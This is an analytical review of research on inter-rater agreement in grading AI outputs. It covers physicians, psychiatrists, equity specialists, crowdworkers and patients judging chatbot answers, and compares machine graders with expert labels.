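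The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). They differed most on tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in the same task. Where the agents flagged a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

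OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review was conservative and missed some overlapping faults. That may be right, but the engineers' higher count could also include false alarms. The agents could check whether nearby code in the project answered questions that the description left open, which partly substitutes for a maintainer's knowledge. The engineers first judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution, but they could then consult the automated analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Both reviews also started from the same 286 tasks, so neither can show what the filter missed.

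OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends it. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Passing a broken task is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

### Maintainers and outsiders on the same patches

None of these projects had maintainers and outside developers review the same patches. METR compared maintainers' judgments with test results, and OpenAI's engineers judged tasks and tests instead of deciding whether to merge a model's work. FrontierCode combines maintainers' criteria with automatic grading. The results therefore cannot show how many of the maintainers' objections a skilled outsider would also have raised.

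METR had come a little closer in an earlier exercise, when its own staff reviewed one model's patches for 18 tasks. But the human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, and METR warns against strictly comparing the two.

A fair test would give both groups the same patches, the same amount of time and the same access to the project's history. At least two people from each group would need to review every patch, because the maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for human work suggests that a single verdict is unreliable. To avoid favoring maintainers by treating their decisions as the correct answers, researchers could merge the patches into copies of the project, make the changes the real project later made, and record which patches broke or needed rewriting. This would test whether maintainers are better at predicting these problems,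 but it would not settle disagreements about style.

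## How far physicians and psychiatrists agree when they grade chatbots

Medicine has much better data on agreement between experts than METR's study of code review, which could not show how often two maintainers would reach the same verdict on one patch. When OpenAI built HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that it released in 2025, it had physicians grade the same chatbot replies.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from the user. An AI model writes the next reply, and a machine grader checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, a reply might earn 9 points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and lose points for dangerous advice.

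To test the machine grader, OpenAI collected the same kind of yes-or-no decisions from physicians. For each decision, a physician read a conversation, a reply and one criterion, then marked the criterion as met or not met. The 34 criteria were general enough to apply to many conversations and covered matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing details. The dataset has 60,896 of these judgments from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases (a case is one reply paired with one criterion). Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases.

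Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, chance alone would produce much of their agreement. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.37, or "fair" agreement.

### Where the variation comes from

A few harsh graders could cause this much disagreement, and so could a few vague criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas tested both explanations with a variance decomposition, which splits the variation in the labels according to its source:

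1. They counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. The variance of these numbers, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.181.
2. They estimated how much physicians differ in overall generosity. This accounted for 0.004, or 2.4% of the total.
3. They estimated how much easier some criteria are to meet than others. This accounted for 0.029, or 15.8%.
4. The remaining 0.148, or 81.8%, depends on the particular case.

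The 2.4% means a typical physician's pass rate is only six or seven percentage points from the average. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a team would gain little from screening out harsh physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to physicians reacting differently from case to case, but their model has no separate term for the case itself, so the figure includes real differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians. If one reply mentions an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians can agree about both and the labels will still vary from one reply to the other.

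The disagreement rate can be used to roughly separate the two. With yes-or-no labels, the variance between two people judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree. Here that variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance. Of those 61 percentage points, 2.4 come from some raters being more generous overall than others.

| Source of variation in the labels | Share of the total |
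|---|---|
| Some physicians are more generous overall | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 15.8% |
| Some replies meet a criterion better than others, and physicians agree about it | About 23% |
| Individual physicians judge the same case differently | About 59% |

The disagreements were also hard to predict. The criterion accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. A statistical model using features such as reply length and the criterion's wording predicted disagreement slightly better than chance, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

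### Missing facts, medical uncertainty and specialty

Missing information did make a difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This is plausible because two physicians may know the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and agree that a reply should admit it. But if a user asks about a drug without mentioning whether she is pregnant, each physician may picture a different patient.

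The finding is of limited use to a team, because these categories explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. No one added or removed information at random, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying. Physicians disagreed more on criteria about seeking context (30.0%) than on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%), so some of the effect may come from the criteria.

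Borgohain and Mariathas did not find that physicians agree more when they grade conversations in their own specialty, but their test was weak. They did not have the physicians' actual specialties, so they had a language model label the specialty of each conversation and assumed that each physician's specialty was the one that came up most often in that physician's cases. On average, that specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. A cardiologist who mostly graded family-medicine questions would have counted as a family doctor, and errors like this could easily hide a real effect.

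### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

HealthBench's physicians answered narrow questions. The three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) made broader judgments about replies to invented messages on problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, comparing their practice ratings. Each then separately scored all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote each one.

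Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was poor on every quality. These are five of the eight:

| Quality | One psychiatrist's score | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

The second column shows how reliable a single psychiatrist's score is, and the third shows the same for the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. By Koo and Li's guideline, even the averages have poor reliability for most of these qualities.

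The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the widest on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in the full results it was slightly higher on hallucinations, at 0.602. The 0.137-point gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but not large on a five-point scale.

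Interviews afterwards suggested that each psychiatrist had a different idea of what makes a good reply:

- **Expert A put safety first.** This psychiatrist began by asking "could this hurt someone?" and usually passed replies that avoided direct harm. A gave the highest scores overall, with an average of 4.19.
- **Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help.** B counted a safe but cold reply as a real failure, because the person might close the chat and not try again. B's average was 3.76.
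- **Expert C emphasized culture and the user's circumstances.** Because a chatbot cannot know these, C wanted it to be explicit about its limits. C's average was 3.64.

The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Rater C gave a high score only if a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.82.

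Jafari and colleagues draw two conclusions that go beyond this evidence. The first concerns boundaries, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. The paper takes this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a steady gap between a lenient rater and a strict one can make alpha negative, even if they never rank two replies in opposite orders.

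They also describe C as finding the replies both less adequate and more harmful, but they are inconsistent about which way the harm scale runs. They first say that 5 is the best score on every quality, then treat C's harm scores of about 4.7 as signs of greater danger. If the first description is right, C thought the replies were safe but bad at stating their limits.

### Noise or different values

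Disagreement like this could be mostly noise. Experts may have too little information, read vague instructions differently or lose concentration. If so, clearer cases and instructions should bring them closer together. The HealthBench result on missing context supports this explanation, as does a pathology study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas. When pathologists in that study re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time, so they were probably not applying a settled philosophy.

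Jafari and colleagues argue instead that experts disagree because they hold different principles, so pushing them towards consensus would produce conformity rather than accuracy. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and Expert C understood the rubric but held a stricter view of what an AI should disclose. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," so no outside fact could show who was right.

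C's boundary scores are hard to explain as carelessness, but the case for principled disagreement on the other qualities is weaker. Only one person holds each outlook, so nobody can separate its effect from that person's habits in using a five-point scale. The interviews came after the ratings, and the researchers used them to explain patterns they had already found. People can also be wrong about how they do things, as with Polanyi's cyclist. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so the study has no measure of random variation in each person's scores to compare with the differences in outlook.

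The two explanations also overlap. Expert B said a rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Raters lack information about the recipient, but the person each psychiatrist imagines may depend on the patients they usually treat.

HealthBench allows a rough check, because a physician with firm principles should be consistently strict or lenient on particular criteria. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this to their model, the criterion's 15.8% share fell by half and the 81.8% did not change. That suggests these consistent differences make up about 8% of the variation, more than general generosity but far less than the 59% that comes from physicians judging the same case differently.

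Even so, some of that 59% could reflect values. A physician might be cautious only about elderly patients who live alone, and the model would count that caution as specific to the case. Researchers could separate the explanations by having the same physicians regrade the same cases after a few weeks, with the missing facts supplied for a random half. Disagreements caused by noise would change between rounds, and the new facts would resolve those caused by missing information, but differences in values would persist.

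Better instructions can also raise agreement without resolving a dispute over values. A team could replace the boundaries score with two questions, one asking whether the reply says it comes from an AI and the other whether it suggests professional help. A and C would presumably give the same answers. They would still disagree about whether disclosing the AI matters, and whoever assigns the points would decide that for them. Jafari and colleagues would rather have experts declare their outlook in advance and keep it with their ratings.

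Some differences between expert standards come from local circumstances rather than noise or values. Physicians in two countries could agree completely about chest pain and still need different grading criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. One criterion, from a Brazilian conversation about chest pain, required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When 18 AI models answered the question in Japanese, none of their 54 replies met the translated criterion, but 48 met a version that required Japan's emergency number, 119.

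### Comparing machine graders with physicians

Several 2026 papers report that machine graders match physicians' labels about as well as other physicians do, or better. Hisada and colleagues had two physicians judge one AI reply in each conversation, and a review group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared nine machine graders with the final labels.

*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on HealthBench's original labels, which record each physician's judgment separately. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same 2,750 replies to a sample of these cases.

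All three papers use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Labels | Machine graders | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues, settled by review | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 against each other; 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels |
| Hisada and colleagues, original HealthBench labels for 52 conversations | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |
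| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, original HealthBench labels for 3,671 conversations | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Zheng and colleagues, two physician groups | 0.759, 0.777 and 0.826 | 0.772 |

The physicians' 0.756 in the first row, which every grader exceeds, is the rate at which they agreed with each other. Against the settled labels, both physicians scored higher than the best grader, but this comparison favors them because their own judgments went into those labels. If the review group sided with one of them on each item they disagreed about, the two would match the settled labels 87.8% of the time on average, however good or bad their judgment was. Their actual scores, 0.858 and 0.898, average 0.878.

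The original HealthBench labels avoid both problems. On those labels, machine graders did worse than physicians on the small sample and slightly better on the full set. Overall, a machine grader matches one physician's labels about as well as another physician does.

### Why matching physicians isn't the same as judging better

A grader can beat physicians at predicting each other without knowing any more medicine. Suppose that physicians share a common view of each case, but each of them independently departs from it 15% of the time because of a slip or a personal preference. Two physicians will agree when both follow the common view or both depart from it:

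0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

A grader that always gives the common view will agree with each physician 85% of the time. It scores higher than an individual physician would because it has no individual mistakes or quirks. If the common view is wrong, the grader is wrong too, but its agreement score doesn't drop.

Training a grader on physicians' labels helps it learn their view. The best grader in ClinConsensus is Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on about 52,000 physician decisions. Training raised its score from 0.777 to 0.826. They tested it on replies from AI models it hadn't seen, but the cases and criteria appear to be the same as in training, so it may partly have learned how these physicians read these particular criteria.

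Zheng's two groups also differed in seniority. The first was mostly residents, doctors still in specialist training, while the second was made up of fully qualified doctors. All three graders agreed more closely with the first group. Residents may apply criteria more literally, or they may have supplied more of the training labels, although the second explanation would account only for the trained grader's result.

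Agreement scores also hide differences in strictness. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1's agreement score was 0.759, nearly as high as the physicians' 0.772, but it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A hospital that used GPT-5.1 to decide whether a chatbot was good enough would get a much harsher verdict than its own physicians would give.

The models that give the best medical answers are not always the best graders, which suggests that matching labels is not a reliable sign of medical skill. In Hisada's tests, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.574 on the health questions and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.488, with Qwen grading the answers. Among the nine models tested as graders, Qwen came first, with 0.851, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last.

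Theimer-Lienhard's team found something similar when it asked models to choose the better of two medical answers. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with clinicians less than any of the smaller open models did (kappa 0.395, compared with 0.587 for Gemma-4-31B). Neither result shows whether the clinicians or the models were right.

Those kappas come from 576 pairs of answers on which every clinician agreed. On all 1,325 pairs that at least two clinicians reviewed, Gemma's kappa against the clinicians' majority fell to 0.361. One clinician's kappa against the majority of the others was 0.309. A grader tested only on undisputed cases will therefore look more reliable than it is on disputed ones, where a team most needs help. Even on the undisputed pairs, clinicians agreed less about which answer was safer (0.306) than about which was clinically sounder (0.509).

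A grader can also apply every criterion correctly, and so agree perfectly with the standard, when the criteria themselves are bad. Hisada and colleagues found two contradictory criteria for a HealthBench conversation about a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant. One took away 10 points for suggesting changes such as skipping or splitting a dose without consulting her psychiatrist, and the other awarded 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip doses. They attribute contradictions like this to combining criteria from several physicians without reconciling them.

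None of these scores measures how many real errors a grader catches, but a test by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues comes closer. A clinician checked 60 items from an early version of their training data and flagged six factual errors and four hallucinations (invented claims). Two machine graders, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, each caught three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. These counts are very small and depend on one clinician's judgment, but Gemma is the same model that slightly outscored physicians on HealthBench's labels.

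## Doctors, equity specialists, patients and crowdworkers judging the same answers

When physicians, patients and other groups judge the same health-related text, they often flag very different numbers of problems. A group that flags more may be finding more real errors, or its members may just be quicker to object.

### More flags or better detection

Psychologists separate these two explanations with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a rater forms an impression of how wrong an answer seems and flags it if the impression passes some threshold. A lower threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that the rater flags by mistake. Skill is the ability to tell wrong answers from sound ones, and the usual measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"):

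d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the rater is guessing. Suppose three raters check 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong:

| Rater | Flags | Errors found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.6 |
| B | 33 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 80 | 1.6 |
| C | 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2.5 |

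B flags more than twice as many answers as A but is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. C finds as many errors as B with far fewer flags. B may still be more useful than A where missing an error is serious, but a team could get much the same result by telling A to flag anything doubtful. Calculating d′ requires a reference standard, and most studies that compare groups of raters on chatbot answers don't have an independent one.

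### Bias in a medical model's answers

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), three groups looked for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model that newer ones have since overtaken. The groups were 11 physicians, 9 specialists in health equity (the study of unfair differences in health between groups) and 262 American consumers with no professional training in either field. Five of the equity specialists also had medical training.

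All three groups rated the answers to 238 questions. More than half were ordinary health questions, and the rest were adversarial questions that the researchers had written to provoke biased answers. Raters said whether each answer contained no, minor or significant bias, and what kind it was.

| Raters | Ratings that reported any bias | Ratings that reported significant bias | Answers a majority called biased | Krippendorff's alpha |
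|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.090 |
| Equity specialists | 21.8% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 0.121 |
| Consumers | 42.9% | 19.6% | 21.0% | 0.024 |

Agreement within each group was barely better than chance. The figures imply that when one physician flagged an answer, a second flagged it only about 16% of the time. The rate was about 31% for equity specialists and 44% for consumers, almost the same as consumers' overall flagging rate.

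The paper also reports Randolph's kappa, which here assumes that raters would agree half the time by chance. Physicians score 0.738 because they flag so little. The consumers' score of 0.521 looks like a mistake, since it is almost exactly their raw agreement, which should give a kappa of about 0.04.

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 and over. The researchers assigned answers at random, so the age groups probably differed in what they counted as bias or how readily they reported it. The oldest consumers reported bias as often as the equity specialists did, so a high flagging rate does not indicate expertise. Black participants also reported bias more often than white participants (59% and 37%), which could reflect experience of biased care as well as a lower threshold for calling an answer biased.

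The gap between physicians and equity specialists is harder to put down to threshold alone. Working back from the agreement figures gives approximate rates for each type of bias:

| Type of bias | Physicians | Equity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | 0.4% | 9% |
| Leaves out some groups' experiences | 2% | 11% |
| Ignores social causes of unequal health | 2% | 8% |
| Uses stereotypes | 2% | 7% |
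| Could lead to some groups getting less care or information | 1% | 5% |
| Accepts a biased premise in the question | 3% | 5% |

Equity specialists reported about 20 times as much inaccuracy as physicians, but less than twice as many failures to challenge a biased premise. Being quicker to object would not by itself explain this difference, because it should produce a roughly similar gap for every type of problem. The 20-fold ratio is unreliable because physicians made only about three reports of inaccuracy. It also doesn't show which group was right. Physicians may have overlooked statements that are false for some patients, or equity specialists may have used "inaccurate" for answers that were merely incomplete.

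The overall gap disappeared on other questions. Pfohl and colleagues also released EquityMedQA, seven sets of adversarial questions. Across these sets, physicians reported bias in 14.1% of answers and equity specialists in 12.6%. On a separate set of ordinary health searches, physicians reported more bias than equity specialists did. Equity specialists even flagged the mixed set more often than the sets meant to provoke bias. Differences between individual raters may explain this, since most of these other answers got only one rating from each group and workloads were very uneven. One physician rated 96 items and another rated 3,006, so a single strict or lenient person could have shifted a group's rate.

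Asking raters to compare two answers reduces the effect of how readily they object, because that readiness doesn't favor either answer. On the ordinary health searches, equity specialists judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor, Med-PaLM, in 19.3% of pairs and more biased in 2.0%. For physicians, the figures were 2.9% and 1.1%. Both groups usually called it a tie. Random choices would have split about evenly, so the equity specialists were responding to some consistent difference between the models. Raters can also favor an answer for its length or polish, however, so the difference may not have been bias.

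Members of each group agreed with one another more on judgments closer to their own training. The raters also saw pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or location. Alpha for whether the two questions called for different answers was 0.284 among physicians and −0.066 among equity specialists. Alpha for whether the model's answers showed bias was −0.113 among physicians and 0.107 among equity specialists.

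Nine questions from another research team, about known medical misconceptions concerning race, came closest to an independent standard. In response to one, Med-PaLM 2 falsely stated that Black people have thicker skin than white people. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged this answer. Med-PaLM had correctly said that skin thickness is unrelated to color. Two of the five equity specialists compared the answers and judged the false one less biased, while only one preferred the correct one. One answer can't establish what share of biased answers either group catches, but Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss more bias than they would like.

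### Three evaluators with different amounts of experience

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared evaluators within one profession. They used 70 questions that clinicians had sent to a German hospital's drug information service in 2023. Three evaluators read the service's answers, which physicians had written or approved, and ChatGPT 3.5's answers, and judged whether each contained factual errors.

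| Evaluator | ChatGPT's answers with errors | Physicians' answers with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 1 year of experience | 45.7% | 5.7% | 40.0 points |
| Advanced, 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% | 25.7 points |
| Expert, 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% | 38.6 points |

Krichevsky and colleagues had only one evaluator at each level of experience, so the differences in detection rates may come from temperament or specialty. The beginner and the advanced evaluator were residents in internal medicine, while the expert was a specialist in clinical pharmacology. All three co-wrote the paper. They say the detection rates reflected the evaluators' expertise, but the beginner flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did.

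The expert also flagged three times as many of the physicians' answers as the beginner did. Some of those answers had real faults. One failed to mention that taking aspirin with tinzaparin, a blood thinner, increases the risk of bleeding. The evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted omissions like this as errors, so the expert may have known more, used a broader definition of an error, or both. If the physicians' answers had all been correct, the expert's extra flags would have been false alarms, and the beginner would have separated the two sources slightly better.

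The evaluators were not supposed to know who had written each answer, but they identified ChatGPT's in at least 69 of the 70 cases. They may therefore have looked harder for errors in ChatGPT's answers. They agreed almost perfectly about which answer was better (an alpha of 0.943) but much less about which answers contained errors (0.486). People who evaluate translations can also disagree about individual errors and still agree about which source is better.

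In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians ranked answers to patients' questions. Their preferences differed little with experience, and every experience group ranked the physician-written answers last, behind those of two AI models. Krichevsky's study found the opposite preference, but here the questions came from the public and the models were different. The physicians did not flag errors, so their rankings are not evidence of error detection.

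Some of ChatGPT's mistakes in the drug study are easy to verify, such as calling Actrapid, a brand of insulin, a painkiller. Researchers could measure what share of such errors each evaluator catches. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a test with known errors, in which pharmacists reviewed 40 written cases containing 90 medication errors and other drug-related problems. They identified the problems 32% more accurately with a language model's help than alone. The errors were in prescriptions, but the same design would work for errors in a chatbot's advice.

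### Crowdworkers and messages of support

Checking whether a message is comforting is much harder than checking whether insulin is a painkiller. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which someone described a personal problem and another person, not a chatbot, replied with support. Three communication researchers, all co-authors, rated the replies on 21 questions from four rating schemes, with 50 conversations for each scheme. The paper compares the researchers' ratings with those of crowdworkers and language models.

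In one of the four sets, the experts rated some conversations as dismissive, and in 48% of these at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply included the words "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Of the four crowdworkers whose views the paper describes, only one called it dismissive.

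The 48% makes individual crowdworkers look worse than they were. Between 2 and 11 of them rated each conversation, and the more people rate a conversation, the more likely it is that at least one will see it differently. If each of n crowdworkers independently has a chance q of seeing validation or understanding in a dismissive reply, then:

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With three crowdworkers, the median number, a q of 20% is enough to produce about 49%. With 11, a q of 6% is enough. The experts still did better, since there were also three of them and none made this mistake relative to another.

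Agreement across all 21 questions is measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Raters | Median kappa across all questions | Kappa on dismissing emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Crowdworkers with experts | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowdworkers, but its question-by-question results support 0.33. Overall, Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was almost as bad as crowdworkers at recognizing dismissive replies. This is arguably the failure that matters most when checking a chatbot meant for people in distress. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ratings similar to Gemini's. All three are old models, and current ones may do better.

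The comparison also favors Gemini. Its instructions explained what makes communication empathic and included three examples that experts had scored, so it could learn the experts' standard. The crowdworkers received varying amounts of guidance, up to an hour of training for one set. Gemini's ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's judgment.

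The crowdworkers' low score comes partly from their more generous ratings. Their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, and a consistent gap like that lowers kappa even if both groups rank the conversations in the same order. Generosity could also explain some of the 48%, since a rater who looks for good intentions may find some validation even in a dismissive reply. Asking crowdworkers which of two replies is more dismissive would help distinguish generosity from an inability to notice the problem.

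In one set, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood or cared for the replies made them feel. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with theirs more closely (median kappa 0.33) than experts' ratings did (0.11). If the purpose of a reply is to comfort its recipient, the recipient's rating is a reasonable standard. Kumar and colleagues caution that both crowdworkers and recipients may have inflated their ratings to be polite, which may partly explain the closer match.

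### Patients and specialists

Medical chatbots are supposed to help patients, but patients may not know enough to recognize bad advice. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), 64 patients and 15 specialist physicians in Germany rated answers to 100 health questions from a public website. Each question had one answer from GPT-4 and one from a physician on the website. Three specialists in the relevant field judged each answer.

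Patients and specialists both rated GPT-4's answers higher than the physicians'. Patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the physicians' 2.98. Specialists rated GPT-4's answers 4.51 for correctness and the physicians' 3.55.

The specialists flagged 16 of GPT-4's answers as potentially harmful and rated these lower for usefulness and correctness than the rest. Patients found flagged and unflagged answers equally useful and empathetic. Armbruster and colleagues conclude that patients cannot recognize the dangers on their own. That may be true, since spotting the danger in one answer required knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. But nobody asked the patients about harm, and a patient could find an answer useful and still doubt its safety.

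The specialists' flags are also a weak standard. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw potential harm, and the three never all flagged the same answer. Flagged answers averaged 3.84 for correctness and the others 4.62, but this gap doesn't confirm the flags, because the averages include scores from the specialists who raised them. One specialist in each trio could produce the gap by scoring the answer about 2.3 points lower, even if the other two scored it as they would an unflagged one.

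*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem, because its two groups of raters used different criteria. Five physicians judged the accuracy, completeness and potential harm of answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 medical questions from Reddit. Ten laypeople judged whether the answers were trustworthy, easy to understand and possible to act on. The physicians clearly distinguished between the models, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about the same. But models can differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to understand. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

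The answers also contained few blatant errors. Physicians flagged invented facts in only one of 450 ratings across all three models. When errors are this rare, researchers need many more answers, or deliberately inserted errors, to compare how well two groups detect them.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about inflammatory bowel disease, avoids the mismatch by asking both groups about accuracy. Physicians rated doctors' answers as slightly more accurate than ChatGPT's, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, and patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate, by roughly 0.3. A difference in strictness can't easily explain these opposite preferences, because a strict rater would rate both sources lower. Patients may have taken thoroughness as a sign of accuracy, since both groups rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete. This would fit a wider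 pattern. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while clinicians found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors.

### Other health professions

Direct comparisons of physicians with nurses, pharmacists or community health workers on the same AI output seem to be rare. The closest example involves medical physicists, who deal with matters such as radiation doses. In *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, physicists and physicians rated three GPT models' answers to patients' questions about scans and other radiology procedures. Physicists concentrated on radiation and technical details, and physicians on medical relevance. Agreement was higher among physicists (intraclass correlation 0.83) than among physicians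 (0.66). This may be because technical questions have more definite answers, so it doesn't show that physicists are better raters.

Dividing the work this way makes sense when the relevant expertise is obvious, but it can't show whether one profession notices errors in another's field. A pharmacist might catch a dangerous drug combination in advice a physician had approved, and a community health worker might notice that a patient can't get to the recommended clinic. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the answers, provided that members of every profession contributed some of them.

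## Turning expert judgment into written criteria

Experts are too expensive to read every answer an AI system produces, so developers ask them to write down what they look for and have generalists or machine graders apply those criteria. HealthBench uses criteria from physicians, and FrontierCode uses criteria from maintainers. If Polanyi was right that nobody can fully describe a skill, such lists will always leave something out. The expert may not think to include a criterion, or the rater may not know enough to apply one that is included.

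### What experts, lay users and models ask for

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria for judging AI answers in dietetics and mathematics teaching. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers wrote criteria for their own fields, and ten lay users who had received help from such professionals and five language models also wrote criteria. Each field had three tasks, such as recommending a breakfast cereal or giving a student a hint in algebra. Everyone first wrote criteria from the task alone, then read three AI answers and added to or revised their list.

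For the cereal task, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fiber and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. One model's criterion required the answer to assess the impact of the added sugar in detail. A generalist could apply the dietitian's criterion by reading the packet, but would need to know some nutrition to apply the model's.

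The models wrote many criteria, but most of these criteria restated the task. The dietitians also considered what the task left out, and often wanted the AI to ask about a person's eating history or preferences before giving advice. The table shows the average number of criteria per person or model on four nutrition themes. The second number in each cell counts only the criteria they added or changed after reading the answers.

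| Theme | Dietitians, before and after | Lay users, before and after | Models, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks follow-up questions | 2.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 | 0, 0 |
| Avoids unsafe diets | 1.2, 2.0 | 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.2 |
| Is easy to understand | 0, 4.2 | 0.6, 1.8 | 1.2, 0.4 |
| Has a clear layout | 0, 1.4 | 1.8, 1.6 | 0.4, 0.2 |

None of the dietitians asked for understandable answers until they had read some real ones. This is an example of criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues' earlier term for how people's standards change as they read outputs.

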